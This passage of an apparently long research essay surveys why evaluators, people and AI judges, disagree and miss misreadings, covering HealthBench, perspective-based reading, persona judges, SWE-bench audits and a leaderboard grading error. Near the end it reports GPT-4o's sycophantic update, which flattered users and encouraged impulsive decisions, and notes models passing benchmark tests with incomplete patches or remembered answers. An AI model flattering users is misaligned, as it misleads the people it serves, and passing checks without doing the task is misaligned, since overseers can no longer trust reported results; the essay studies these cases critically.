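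### Perspectives to keep or noise to reduce?

Researchers disagree about what to do when groups of evaluators differ. In the DICES study, Aroyo and colleagues choose the term "diversity" over "bias" because they don't assume that differences between raters need to be removed. Jafari and colleagues add that averaging the scores of experts with different philosophies can produce a verdict that none of them holds. The opposing view is that much disagreement comes from carelessness or poor instructions, so preserving it would preserve mistakes.

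The best evidence for the second view comes from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for testing AI models, in which physicians decided whether a model's reply met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of the cases. As 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.36. HealthBench's creators reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, apparently on a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, and found the same range between physicians and an AI judge.

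Unlike the three psychiatrists, the physicians showed few consistent differences in strictness. Most of the variation in their verdicts depended on the case, and which physician gave the verdict explained only 2.4% of it. Leaving out the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

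| Kind of uncertainty | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the conversation was unclear or lacked information as when the medicine itself was uncertain. This suggests that differing medical opinions were not the main cause of disagreement, and that clearer test cases would remove some of it without suppressing anyone's considered view.

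However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison is also observational. Physicians disagreed most about criteria for whether a reply asks for more context, and these criteria may apply mainly to conversations that lack it. A stronger test would be to add the missing details to the same conversations and check whether the physicians then agree.

Asking the same people twice can show whether disagreement also comes from raters answering inconsistently. In Aroyo and colleagues' study of raters in India and the United States, 19 people took part in both rounds. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Stable differences in values would not produce these reversals, although some people may have changed their minds. Repeating the questions can't identify a systematic misreading, though, because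 raters would make the same mistake in both rounds.

Researchers can separate how people read a text from which outcome they prefer by changing the stakes while keeping the wording the same. For half of the laypeople Solan and colleagues studied, a finding of pollution or earth movement meant that the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant that the insurer did not. The answers hardly changed, so people apparently disagreed about what the words meant rather than favoring or opposing insurers.

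Researchers could use the DICES conversations to test directly whether experts catch misreadings or merely apply stricter standards. The experts recorded a reason for each label, so researchers could show the crowd those reasons for the 105 or so conversations that only the experts considered unsafe. Raters who had overlooked a violation or misunderstood a question could then correct their verdicts, while those who had seen the problem and thought it harmless would have no reason to change theirs. Some raters might change their verdicts simply because they defer to experts, so the researchers should also include invented reasons for conversations that the experts had considered safe.

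## Can different viewpoints be assigned instead of recruited?

Recruiting evaluators from several countries and professions is slow and expensive. A cheaper approach is to assign different viewpoints to a team's existing evaluators. One person might read as the future user of a program and another as its tester, or a single AI model might judge the same output several times, playing a different character each time.

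### Designer, tester and user

In the 1990s, software engineers assigned viewpoints to readers with a technique called perspective-based reading. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) tested it on professional developers at NASA, who looked for defects in requirements documents, which state what a planned program must do. Each reader played a designer, a tester or a user, and had to produce a rough design, a set of tests or a user's manual, respectively. The tester also had to ask whether a programmer might interpret each requirement differently.

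Twelve developers took part in a pilot in 1994, and another 14 in the main experiment in 1995. They first searched two documents for defects in their usual way. Two days later, each learned one of the roles and searched two more. One document in each pair described something familiar, a cash machine or a parking garage, and the other came from NASA's flight software. The researchers had planted between 15 and 29 defects in each document.

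The developers worked alone. Basili and colleagues then grouped them into imaginary teams of three and credited each team with every defect that at least one member had found. The table gives the average share of planted defects found.

| | One reader, usual method | One reader, assigned role | Three readers, usual method | Three readers, one in each role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, general documents | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
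| Pilot, NASA documents | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Main experiment, general documents | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| Main experiment, NASA documents | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

The teams' gains were statistically significant in the main experiment but not, by the usual standard, in the pilot. They don't show that the three roles complement each other. On the general documents in the main experiment, teams with roles found 29% more defects than teams without them, and single readers with a role found 30% more than single readers without one. In the pilot the figures were 19% and 21%. Most of the teams' gain may therefore have come from each member finding more defects individually, perhaps because the role gave them something to do. Practice could also have helped, since every group used the usual method first and none used it on both days.

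### Do the roles find different defects?

A better test would compare a team of one designer, one tester and one user with a team of three designers. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, came close to this. They gave the cash machine and parking garage documents to 30 master's students at Lund University, ten in each role, and the roles did not differ significantly in which defects they found. When many readers in one role found a defect, readers in the other roles usually found it too.

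Finding no significant difference is weak evidence by itself. Regnell and colleagues ran a simulation to check that their test could have detected one, but it used ten readers per role for each document, while the experiment had only five.

The published record of which reader found which defect allows a more direct comparison for the parking garage document, which had 30 defects. (The counts for the other document are inconsistent.) Averaged over all possible teams, three readers found 14.3 defects whether they had the same role or different roles. Six of the defects were not found by any of the 15 readers.

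Regnell and colleagues also summarise nine earlier experiments on perspective-based reading and a related technique, which assigns each reader a type of defect to look for. Five found an advantage for assigned reading, three found no clear advantage, and one compared two versions of it. Assigning defect types worked well in two American experiments but not consistently in three European ones that used the same documents.

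A later analysis suggested two possible reasons. The American readers knew the documents' notation better, and one document described a car's cruise control, which was more common in the United States. If either explanation is right, telling readers what to look for helped mainly those who had the background to recognise it, but the data could not show whether either was right.

In *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, Ciolkowski (2009) statistically combined the available experiments. Teams that used perspective-based reading on requirements did better than teams with no particular method, but worse than teams that used a checklist. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias.

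In all these experiments, the readers were looking for faults in the instruction. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a role widens a reader's search than of whether it changes how the reader understands a sentence.

### Evaluators who differ anyway

Evaluators often find different things even when nobody gives them different roles. Usability specialists call this the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analysed the same four videotapes of people using a program. Together they found 93 problems. Only 20% of these appeared on all four evaluators' lists, and 46% appeared on just one.

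The usual measure of overlap is any-two agreement:

any-two agreement = problems that both evaluators found / problems that either evaluator found

If one evaluator finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and six of these are on both lists, they have found 16 different problems and their agreement is 6/16, or 38%. Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviews eleven studies in which the average agreement ranged from 5% to 65%. Both novices and experienced evaluators differed in which problems they found, and they differed on severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

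Sauro's later review of 33 results, *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, found a median agreement of 27%. Agreement was 59% in the studies where all the evaluators watched the same people use the product. Much of the variety therefore comes from what evaluators happen to see. Some may also come from how researchers match the evaluators' lists, since only one of the studies Sauro reviewed defined when two descriptions count as the same problem.

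Low overlap between evaluators' findings doesn't mean that each evaluator missed many real faults, because some of the findings may be false alarms. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute part of the low overlap to vague criteria, which let evaluators accept anything as a usability problem. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) likewise notes that pooling independent readers' findings can produce more false alarms.

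The evaluator effect also makes it harder to tell whether assigned roles help. Three evaluators with different roles will produce different lists of problems, but so will three evaluators without roles. An experiment can show that the roles made a difference only if it compares teams of the same size with and without them.

### How many people does it take to find a misunderstood question?

Survey researchers face a problem closer to the grant office's. To check whether people will understand a question as its author meant it, they ask volunteers to think aloud while answering a draft. In *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, Blair and Conrad (2011) tested how many of these interviews are enough.

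They took 60 questions from established surveys and altered each one so that it would probably confuse some people. Ten interviewers, who didn't know about the alterations, each questioned nine people. Two coders then went through the interviews and noted where someone had misunderstood a question or had some other difficulty likely to produce a wrong answer. They counted 210 different problems.

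On average, five interviews revealed 47 of the 210 problems, 20 revealed about half, and 50 revealed 80%. Small samples were better at finding serious problems than minor ones. Even so, with 25 interviews, about a fifth of the most serious problems had less than a 50% chance of being found. There may also be more than 210 problems, because it took all 90 interviews to find that many and further interviews might have found more.

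Blair and Conrad explain why misunderstandings are particularly hard to find. Someone who doesn't understand a survey question gets stuck, and the interviewer notices. But suppose the question is "Do you own a car?" and its author means to include small trucks. Someone who owns only a small truck and thinks trucks don't count simply answers "no", and the interviewer has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

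They therefore multiply the chance that a person has the problem by the chance that the interview reveals it, then apply the same detection formula as for evaluators. If 5% of people misunderstand a question and interviews reveal 90% of these misunderstandings, 65 interviews give a 95% chance of finding the problem. If interviews reveal only 40%, it takes 148 interviews to have the same chance.

Better probing questions can raise the second probability, much as the tester's question about other interpretations might. They don't change the first, which depends on who the people are and how they understand the words.

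### Thirty-two characters, one model

Developers now assign roles to AI judges by writing a persona into the prompt. *IACDM* (2026), for example, describes a software development method in which an AI model reviews a design through up to 19 specialised "lenses". The paper cites Regnell and colleagues' result and concedes that if three perspectives were not distinct for people, there is no prior reason to expect 19 to be distinct for a language model.

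The most detailed study of such judges is *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (Jung and Na, 2026). Jung and Na created 32 characters, such as a retired nurse and a chief technology officer, each with an age, a region, a level of expertise and a personality profile, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play them all. Each judge talked with GPT-5.4 on 15 tasks, rather than grading finished outputs, and kept a diary scoring the replies and noting their strengths and weaknesses. Jung and Na then repeated the experiment with GLM-5 as the judge and DeepSeek V3.2 as the model under test, bringing the total to 960 conversations.

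When all 32 judges repeated one task, their first and second scores had almost no correlation (0.003), though the panel's average changed by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistent differences between judges, such as one being stricter than another, explained only 0.3% of the variation in scores in the first experiment and 1% in the second.

Jung and Na attribute the stable average to diversity, because each judge examines the model from a different angle and their errors cancel out. The repeat gives little support to this explanation, though it covered only one task. If a persona gave a judge a lasting view of a task, a judge who scored the model low the first time should tend to do so again. Random variation would produce the observed correlation of almost zero, and averaging 32 random errors would also give a stable result.

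### More judges, more issues

Adding judges kept turning up new issues after the scores had settled. With eight judges, the reliability of the panel's average score was 82% of its value with 32 judges, but the panel had found only 42% of the issues that the larger one did. Each doubling of the panel added roughly 60% more issues. A team that stopped adding judges once the score was steady would therefore have missed most of the issues a larger panel found.

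Jung and Na counted issues by having a program group notes with similar meanings. They acknowledge that nobody checked whether each issue was real, whereas the defects in the NASA documents had been planted. The growth also depends on how similar two notes must be to count as one issue. Across the settings Jung and Na tried, doubling the panel increased the number of issues by between 39% and 87%.

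Some indirect evidence suggests that the judges noticed real problems. Jung and Na had people carry out the same tasks and then read three of the judges' diaries. Of these people, 41% said the AI had found issues they had missed, while 19% said they had found issues the AI had missed.

The personas accounted for little of the growth in issues found. When Jung and Na ran 32 identical judges with no persona, the scores settled at the same rate and the number of issues grew almost as steeply. Conversations with a language model vary by chance, so a judge that holds more of them will find more problems.

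A smaller experiment, with three tasks and eight judges per task, compared different kinds of persona:

| Judges | Observations per conversation |
|---|---|
| Eight detailed personas | 13.2 |
| The same judge repeated eight times | 12.8 |
| Eight simple personas | 9.0 |
| No persona | 8.6 |

Detailed personas produced about 50% more observations than simple ones. But repeating one judge, apparently with a detailed persona, produced almost as many as using eight different ones. This resembles the NASA result, where having a role seemed to help each reader whether or not the others had different roles. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the counts of observations per conversation may include duplicates, and eight different personas might have produced fewer of them.

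The personas most clearly affected what the judges asked. In a task about a program that kept timing out, an expert persona began by describing the servers involved and a pattern that recurred every six or seven hours, so the model had to offer a specific diagnosis. A novice persona said only that the problem came and went, so general advice was enough. Across all the tasks, expert personas reported issues in 114 categories and novices in 60. When another model scored the transcripts without knowing the personas, it also gave the experts' conversations slightly lower scores, which suggests that the experts asked harder questions.

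A judge of a finished output has no such opportunity, because it can't change what the model was asked. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small models on deciding whether a student's answer matched a reference answer. They gave the best of these judges six personas, including a strict one, a lenient one and one concerned with safety. Accuracy changed by at most 0.55%, which gives little sign that the persona changed how the judge understood the task. The personas may still have made different mistakes, because two judges can be equally accurate and wrong on different items.

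### Imitating a group from the outside

Personas based on nationality, gender or disability have a more ambitious purpose, which is to supply the viewpoints of people the team has not recruited. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether personas can do this. The researchers asked four models to answer questions as members of 16 groups in the United States, and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people. Some people spoke for their own group, while others imitated a group they did not belong to.

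For several groups, the models' answers resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than its members' own answers. Wang and colleagues asked what life is like for members of each group and made 24 comparisons per group, using six measures on four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

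Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because writers online rarely state their own identity. When a text mentions a group explicitly, the author is often someone outside it.

The models also understated the variety within groups. 100 answers from one persona varied less than the answers of 100 real members. When Wang and colleagues made GPT-4's output more random, its answers became incoherent before they varied in meaning as much as people's did. This loss of variety is serious for a team looking for misreadings, because the useful evaluator may be the one member of a group who reads a sentence differently from the rest.

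The flattening appeared on every question, but the resemblance to outsiders appeared only on some. When the models had to explain whether a message was toxic, which is closer to an evaluator's work, the personas made very little difference, so they avoided the caricature but added few new viewpoints. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may imitate people better, but *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) still lists stereotyping and worse performance for some identities among the known risks of such prompts.

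Wang and colleagues also tested whether personas could widen the range of a model's answers, for example about the possible harms of a new app. Random biographies usually produced the widest range, partly because the answers repeated details from the biographies. Star signs and personality types also widened the range. A persona can therefore broaden a model's answers without representing anyone's real point of view.

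One response is to give the judge more than a label. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), a paper on user interface evaluation, criticises personas that are only lists of traits and bases each persona's ratings on its own documented evidence. Other researchers train models on the past judgments of particular people. Both methods give the model information about how people judge, but someone has to collect it from those people first.

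### Where to look and how to read

To catch a misreading, an evaluator usually has to read the instruction correctly and also notice that the output conflicts with it. Suppose 10% of a pool read the grant office's date stamps day-first, and half of them notice the model's mistake. Then 5% of the pool would object, and a group of 20 evaluators would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them. A role that made everyone examine the stamps closely could raise the share to 10% and the chance to 88%. But the role wouldn't help if everyone in the pool read the stamps month-first.

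A role can sometimes help a reader correct a misreading by pointing them to evidence against it. Take the application that the applicant signed on 28 April and the office stamped 04/05. A month-first reader who looks only at the stamp sees 5 April and approves the verdict. If the same reader is assigned to be an auditor who compares all the dates on a form, the application will seem to have arrived more than three weeks before the applicant signed it. That gives the auditor a reason to open the handbook, even if they have never heard of the British convention. Roles that give the evaluator a task, like those in the NASA experiment, seem more likely to work in this way than roles that only list personality traits.

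Assigning viewpoints may work better with language models than with people. An American who has never seen a day-first date can't read one as a Briton would on request, but a model's training data probably included both conventions, so telling the model to judge as a British clerk might get it to read the day first. Researchers could test this by giving one model several personas and measuring whether its errors fall on different items under each one. None of these persona studies did so.

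The closest evidence is discouraging, though it concerns ordinary changes to prompts rather than assigned viewpoints. Rewording the prompt hardly changed how much the errors of Kohli's nine judges overlapped. In Amazon's study of product descriptions, errors were more similar across prompts than across models.

Even if the British clerk persona worked, someone would have to think of assigning it. A team that suspects the dates might cause trouble can look up the format itself, and otherwise it will include the right persona only by luck. A recruited evaluator can bring knowledge that nobody thought to ask for. The engineers who misjudged the water tank needed someone who knew about the waves, and assigning each other roles would not have given them that knowledge.

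## Do people, AI judges and automatic tests catch one another's misreadings?

People, AI judges and automatic tests work so differently that one may easily catch a mistake that another misses. But an evaluator may catch a mistake only because it had more time or more information about where to look. In that case, giving the original evaluator the same time or information might help as much as adding a different kind of evaluator.

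### Wrong assumptions that AI judges accepted

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on answers with planted faults. They used AI models to produce 2,400 altered versions of GPT-4-Turbo's answers to 500 prompts. Of these, 1,884 contained a fault and 516 contained only harmless changes, such as paraphrases. The judges were leading models then but are now long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

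Among the altered answers, the 81 that made a wrong assumption about the instruction were the closest to misreadings. When GPT-4-Turbo scored answers one at a time and explained its scores, it failed to mark down 69 of these 81, compared with 34 of 149 answers with calculation errors. Only seven of the 69 explanations mentioned an error. It lowered its score for the other 12 (15%), but it also changed its score for 29% of the harmless alterations, so a lower score did not show that it had detected a misreading.

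GPT-4-Turbo did even worse when it saw the original and altered answers together and had to choose the better one. The table shows its choices for the 81 pairs. The last column includes ties and cases where its choice depended on the order of the answers.

| Guidance for the judge | Chose the original | Chose the faulty answer | No consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, verdict only | 6 | 25 | 50 |
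| None, verdict with explanation | 4 | 43 | 34 |
| Detailed rules | 3 | 57 | 21 |
| A quality to focus on | 2 | 62 | 17 |
| Rules and a quality to focus on | 2 | 65 | 14 |

More guidance made the judge more likely to prefer the misreading, even though it cut the overall share of instruction-following faults the judge missed from 83% to 61%. A team that looked only at the overall figure would have thought the guidance was working. The judge's preference for its own writing can't explain the pattern, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers in each pair. The judge may have treated specificity as a sign of quality, since an answer that assumes more can also be more specific.

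Using a different model helped a little. When scoring the 81 answers one at a time, Gemini 1.5 Pro marked down 25, GPT-4-Turbo 12 and Claude 3 Opus 10. Even if no two models had marked down the same answer, the three together would have missed 34.

Seeing the original answer as a reference helped some judges much more than others. With it, Gemini gave full marks to none of the 81 faulty answers, though it also withheld full marks from two thirds of the harmless versions. GPT-4-Turbo still gave full marks to 50 of the 81 faulty answers, about the same proportion as for the harmless versions.

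The study doesn't show that people would have done better. Seventeen graduate students confirmed that the faults were real, but a program highlighted every change for them, and they had an explanation of what was supposed to be wrong. A fair comparison would give people only the instruction and the altered answer.

Newer judges have had similar trouble, as the planted engineering errors in *EngTrace* showed.

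### What counts as a faithful interpretation?

People and AI judges may also understand the purpose of a task differently. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, using interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Five models had to explain in one sentence what the speaker was trying to express in each of 712 excerpts, without merely repeating the words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all the answers through an Amazon evaluation service, and trained people independently rated 60 of them, three per answer.

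In one excerpt, an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", which a model interpreted as astonishment. Human raters gave this interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the AI judge gave it only 2 for faithfulness because the interpretation added information that the speaker had not explicitly stated. In another excerpt, a speaker said, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The AI judge gave this interpretation 5, while the human raters gave it an average of 2.22.

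The judge's objection to the first answer conflicts with the instruction, which asked the models to go beyond the literal words. This looks like a misreading that people caught, and it resembles the overly literal reading of rubrics in the essay study.

However, the people and the judge used different criteria. Amazon's service defines faithfulness as staying grounded in the context and avoiding unsupported information, while the people rated how well an answer captured the speaker's meaning. The judge may have interpreted its own criterion correctly. Giving the judge the people's rubric would show how much of the difference came from the criteria.

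The judge was also too generous about coherence. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers an average of 4.88 out of 5, compared with 4.06 from the people, even though the answers often broke off in the middle of a sentence.

Han and colleagues conclude that AI judges are suitable for eliminating weak models but not for choosing between good ones. The judge and the people placed the same two models at the bottom, but with only five models, two random rankings would agree on the bottom two one time in ten. The human ratings also varied, and only the average of three people's ratings was reasonably reliable.

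### Tests that ask for more than the instruction

Unlike planted faults, real errors usually become known because somebody caught them. These cases can show how one evaluator catches another's error, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the errors that everyone missed.

One of the best-documented cases concerns SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real projects on the code-sharing website GitHub. An AI model receives the code and a description of a problem, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes automatic tests, which came with the original developers' solution and are hidden from the model.

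In one task, a user complained that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The tests required the function to display a warning with exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. A patch that made the setting work would therefore fail, even though the description allowed that solution.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and incomplete descriptions. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. They flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of the tasks and incomplete descriptions in 38.3%, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for a new version, SWE-bench Verified.

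Here the people succeeded because they compared the tests with the description. Running the tests only compares a patch's behavior with the results specified in the tests, so more runs would have produced the same unfair verdicts.

### A second look at the same tasks

The screening missed many flawed tasks. In early 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 of these (59.4%) had serious flaws. The tests for one task used a function called "get_annotation", whose name wasn't in the description. In another, the description covered one problem but the tests checked the solutions to three.

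At least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were therefore flawed, even though three developers had reviewed each one without raising a serious objection. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had independently examined the benchmark and estimated that about 5% to 10% of its tasks were invalid. The later audit's higher figure could partly reflect stricter standards.

The reviewers in 2026 were software engineers, as in 2024, so their success had little to do with a difference in profession. But at least six of them reviewed each task, another team rechecked their objections, and OpenAI knew from o3's failures where to look. Adding reviewers can make a large difference by itself. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one of three would notice it 66% of the time, and at least one of six would notice it 88% of the time.

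Starting from a model's failures is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct patches. But if o3 passed a task because it misread the task the same way the test's author did, that task would not be among the 138.

A flaw in a task can also go unnoticed when a model passes for the wrong reason. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from information about a later version of the software, so its success doesn't show that the description was clear enough.

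### Engineers and AI agents review another benchmark

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which compared engineers with AI agents.

An automated filter first selected 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents that could run code investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249.

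The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that checked too little, so an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. This flaw matters most for misreadings because it lets a wrong interpretation count as correct.

It isn't certain that the engineers were right about the additional tasks, because nobody checked the two sets of verdicts against an external standard. The engineers also had more information, since they could read the automated analysis after forming their own opinion and before choosing a label. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the audit can't show how many flaws the filter missed.

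Broken tasks also lowered scores less than one might expect. The highest pass rate OpenAI gives for the benchmark is 80.3%, or about 144 failures. Even if all of these were on tasks that the engineers considered broken, the model would have passed the other 105. It may have passed some of them with incomplete patches, or because it had seen the solutions in training.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

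Tests can also be too lenient because they cover only part of what a project needs. A patch may pass them and still break something else or make the code hard to maintain.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI models. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch, without knowing who had written it. METR estimates that they would reject about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

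To measure that inconsistency, METR included 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would receive an adjusted rate of 50%.

The maintainers had less information than usual because they could not run any tests themselves, though they knew that the patches had passed automatic tests. When they found a real problem, it was because they knew the project and its standards, which the tests did not cover. An earlier and smaller study, METR (2025), also suggests that automatic scoring may overestimate how well AI agents perform in practice. METR's own staff reviewed the work in that study, so people outside a project can also notice some of these problems.

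Maintainers refused many patches for reasons other than misreadings. They could object that a patch failed to solve the problem, broke other code or was of poor quality. Only the first objection suggests that the model may have misunderstood the description, and even then it may have simply made a programming mistake. Refusals over style often concern standards that the description didn't mention. METR also notes that the models had one attempt, whereas human developers normally get feedback and a chance to revise.

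METR also checked, on a small scale, whether the maintainers would accept patches that had failed the tests. They reviewed 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, and accepted a patch for only one problem. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many of the tests were unfair, but the sample is too small to settle the matter, since the result is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 19% of problems.

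METR counts the exception as a valid patch that the tests wrongly rejected. But the maintainers couldn't run the code, so the tests may have caught a fault that the maintainers missed. Someone would have to examine the failed test to find out which evaluator was right.

### Testers who felt that something was off

Sometimes an evaluator notices a problem and the organisation goes ahead anyway. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

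OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model did well on the company's test sets and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discourages it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

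The testers had an advantage over the automatic tests because they talked with the model at length and weren't limited to prepared questions. They also judged it by a different standard from the users, since the testers knew the Model Spec well and the users only had to indicate which replies they preferred. OpenAI was mistaken to treat the users' approval as evidence that the model was behaving as intended, but a user who enjoys flattery hasn't misread anything.

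The testers only partly caught the problem. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Their warning is also easy to overrate in hindsight, because if testers feel uneasy about most updates, including harmless ones, their unease is weak evidence of a problem with any particular update. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates. The evidence that persuaded the company came from two days of use after the release, when far more people were talking to the model.

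### Two developers test each other's models

Expert testers who work for a model's developer may share the developer's assumptions, which is one reason to involve outsiders. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. According to VentureBeat, both found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), and that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

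When two competitors reach the same conclusion, it is harder to blame the result on one company's bias. But their agreement doesn't show that one evaluator caught what another had missed. Finding such cases would require comparing each company's results with the developer's own earlier tests of the same model. It would also help to know whether the outside company used new tests or just spent more time on familiar ones, which the developer could do itself.

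### Recalculating a published ranking

Outsiders found errors that insiders had missed on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents. One of its benchmarks asks an agent to change flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran the same models with two kinds of supporting software: "Tool-Calling", written for this benchmark, and the "Generalist", meant for many kinds of task. The Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower on tasks that involved the airline's database, which suggested that general-purpose agents are less accurate.

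Liu (2026) shows in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that the difference came from the grading program, which graded a conversation only if it ended in one of the ways the program recognised. The Generalist often ended conversations differently, so the program graded only 51% of the Generalist's conversations, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. The program graded 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations.

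Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own rules to every conversation. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared.

Most of the improvement came from tasks in which the agent only had to look something up. The rules count such a task as correct whenever the database stays unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that the Generalist had served all those customers well. But in 23 conversations that HAL had recorded as failures, the agent had made exactly the changes the task required.

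To grade a conversation, the grading program carried out the correct actions itself, and HAL's records often listed these among the agent's actions. In 58 records, the agent had taken no action, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. A person or AI judge who trusted these records would have credited the agent with the program's actions.

Liu recalculated the results from the underlying data in HAL's published archives, which HAL's own team could also have done. The audit took a few days and did not involve running any AI models. The team confirmed Liu's findings within five weeks and added warnings to the website, but left the original figures in place. Liu points out that publishing each score with the share of conversations that had been graded would have exposed the problem.

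In this case, running a simple check caught what people had accepted. A program that redid the arithmetic could also easily find the planted calculation errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed, though this would not expose a misreading.

Liu's first audit, like HAL's grading program, used too narrow a rule. It counted a conversation as graded only if the correct actions appeared at the end of the record. In 73 of the Generalist's conversations they appeared in the middle, so the audit wrongly counted these as ungraded. Liu later corrected the figures.

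Liu also found an error in the software for regrading old results on another benchmark, τ²-bench. Some of the benchmark's tests use a "solo" mode, which the software recognised by looking for one agent name. Four files came from a solo agent with a slightly different name, so the software treated them as ordinary conversations and left out tools that the recorded actions needed. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points. The software did not report an error, but Liu could trace the cause because a similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score.

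## How should a pool be built, and its verdicts combined?

A team that wants to catch misreadings has to choose evaluators, collect their verdicts and decide what to do when they disagree. Researchers have tested ways of combining verdicts much more than ways of choosing evaluators or collecting their verdicts, so most advice on building a pool is inferred from the mathematics and individual cases.

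### Start from the wrong readings

The team begins by listing ways to misread the instruction. At the grant office, someone might reverse the day and month, check the signature date instead of the stamp, or count an application that arrives on 1 May as late. The team then looks for evaluators likely to differ on those points, such as a person who grew up with day-first dates.

This step is an inference, since none of the studies described so far compared a pool built from such a list with one built by nationality or developer. The reason to use a list is that one well-chosen person may find a misreading obvious when only 6% of a general pool would notice it. Because the list will be incomplete, some places should go to people chosen for other reasons.

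Some evidence suggests that mixing models helps when the judges are AIs. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested groups of three judges that ran on different models and could also differ in other settings, such as the prompt and the rating scale. These groups had 37% less bias than the average single judge when rating sentiment, and 35% less when rating toxicity. Groups whose judges differed only in the model had more bias. But these reductions are relative to the average judge, not the best one, and lower average bias doesn't show that any judge caught a misreading.

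A pilot can show whether the chosen evaluators differ. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) removed each of its three AI judges in turn and checked how often the other two disagreed, because the third judge's vote then decides the result. It concluded that no judge was redundant. However, one judge was stricter than the others, and strictness alone can make a vote decisive. Counting the confirmed misreadings that only one evaluator found would be more useful.

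Choosing the evaluators may matter more than choosing the voting rule. Arbuzov models employers who each use three interviewers and either average their scores or give each interviewer a veto. How much a candidate's chances varied between employers depended on how similar the interviewers' biases were, and hardly at all on the voting rule.

### Write down the reading first

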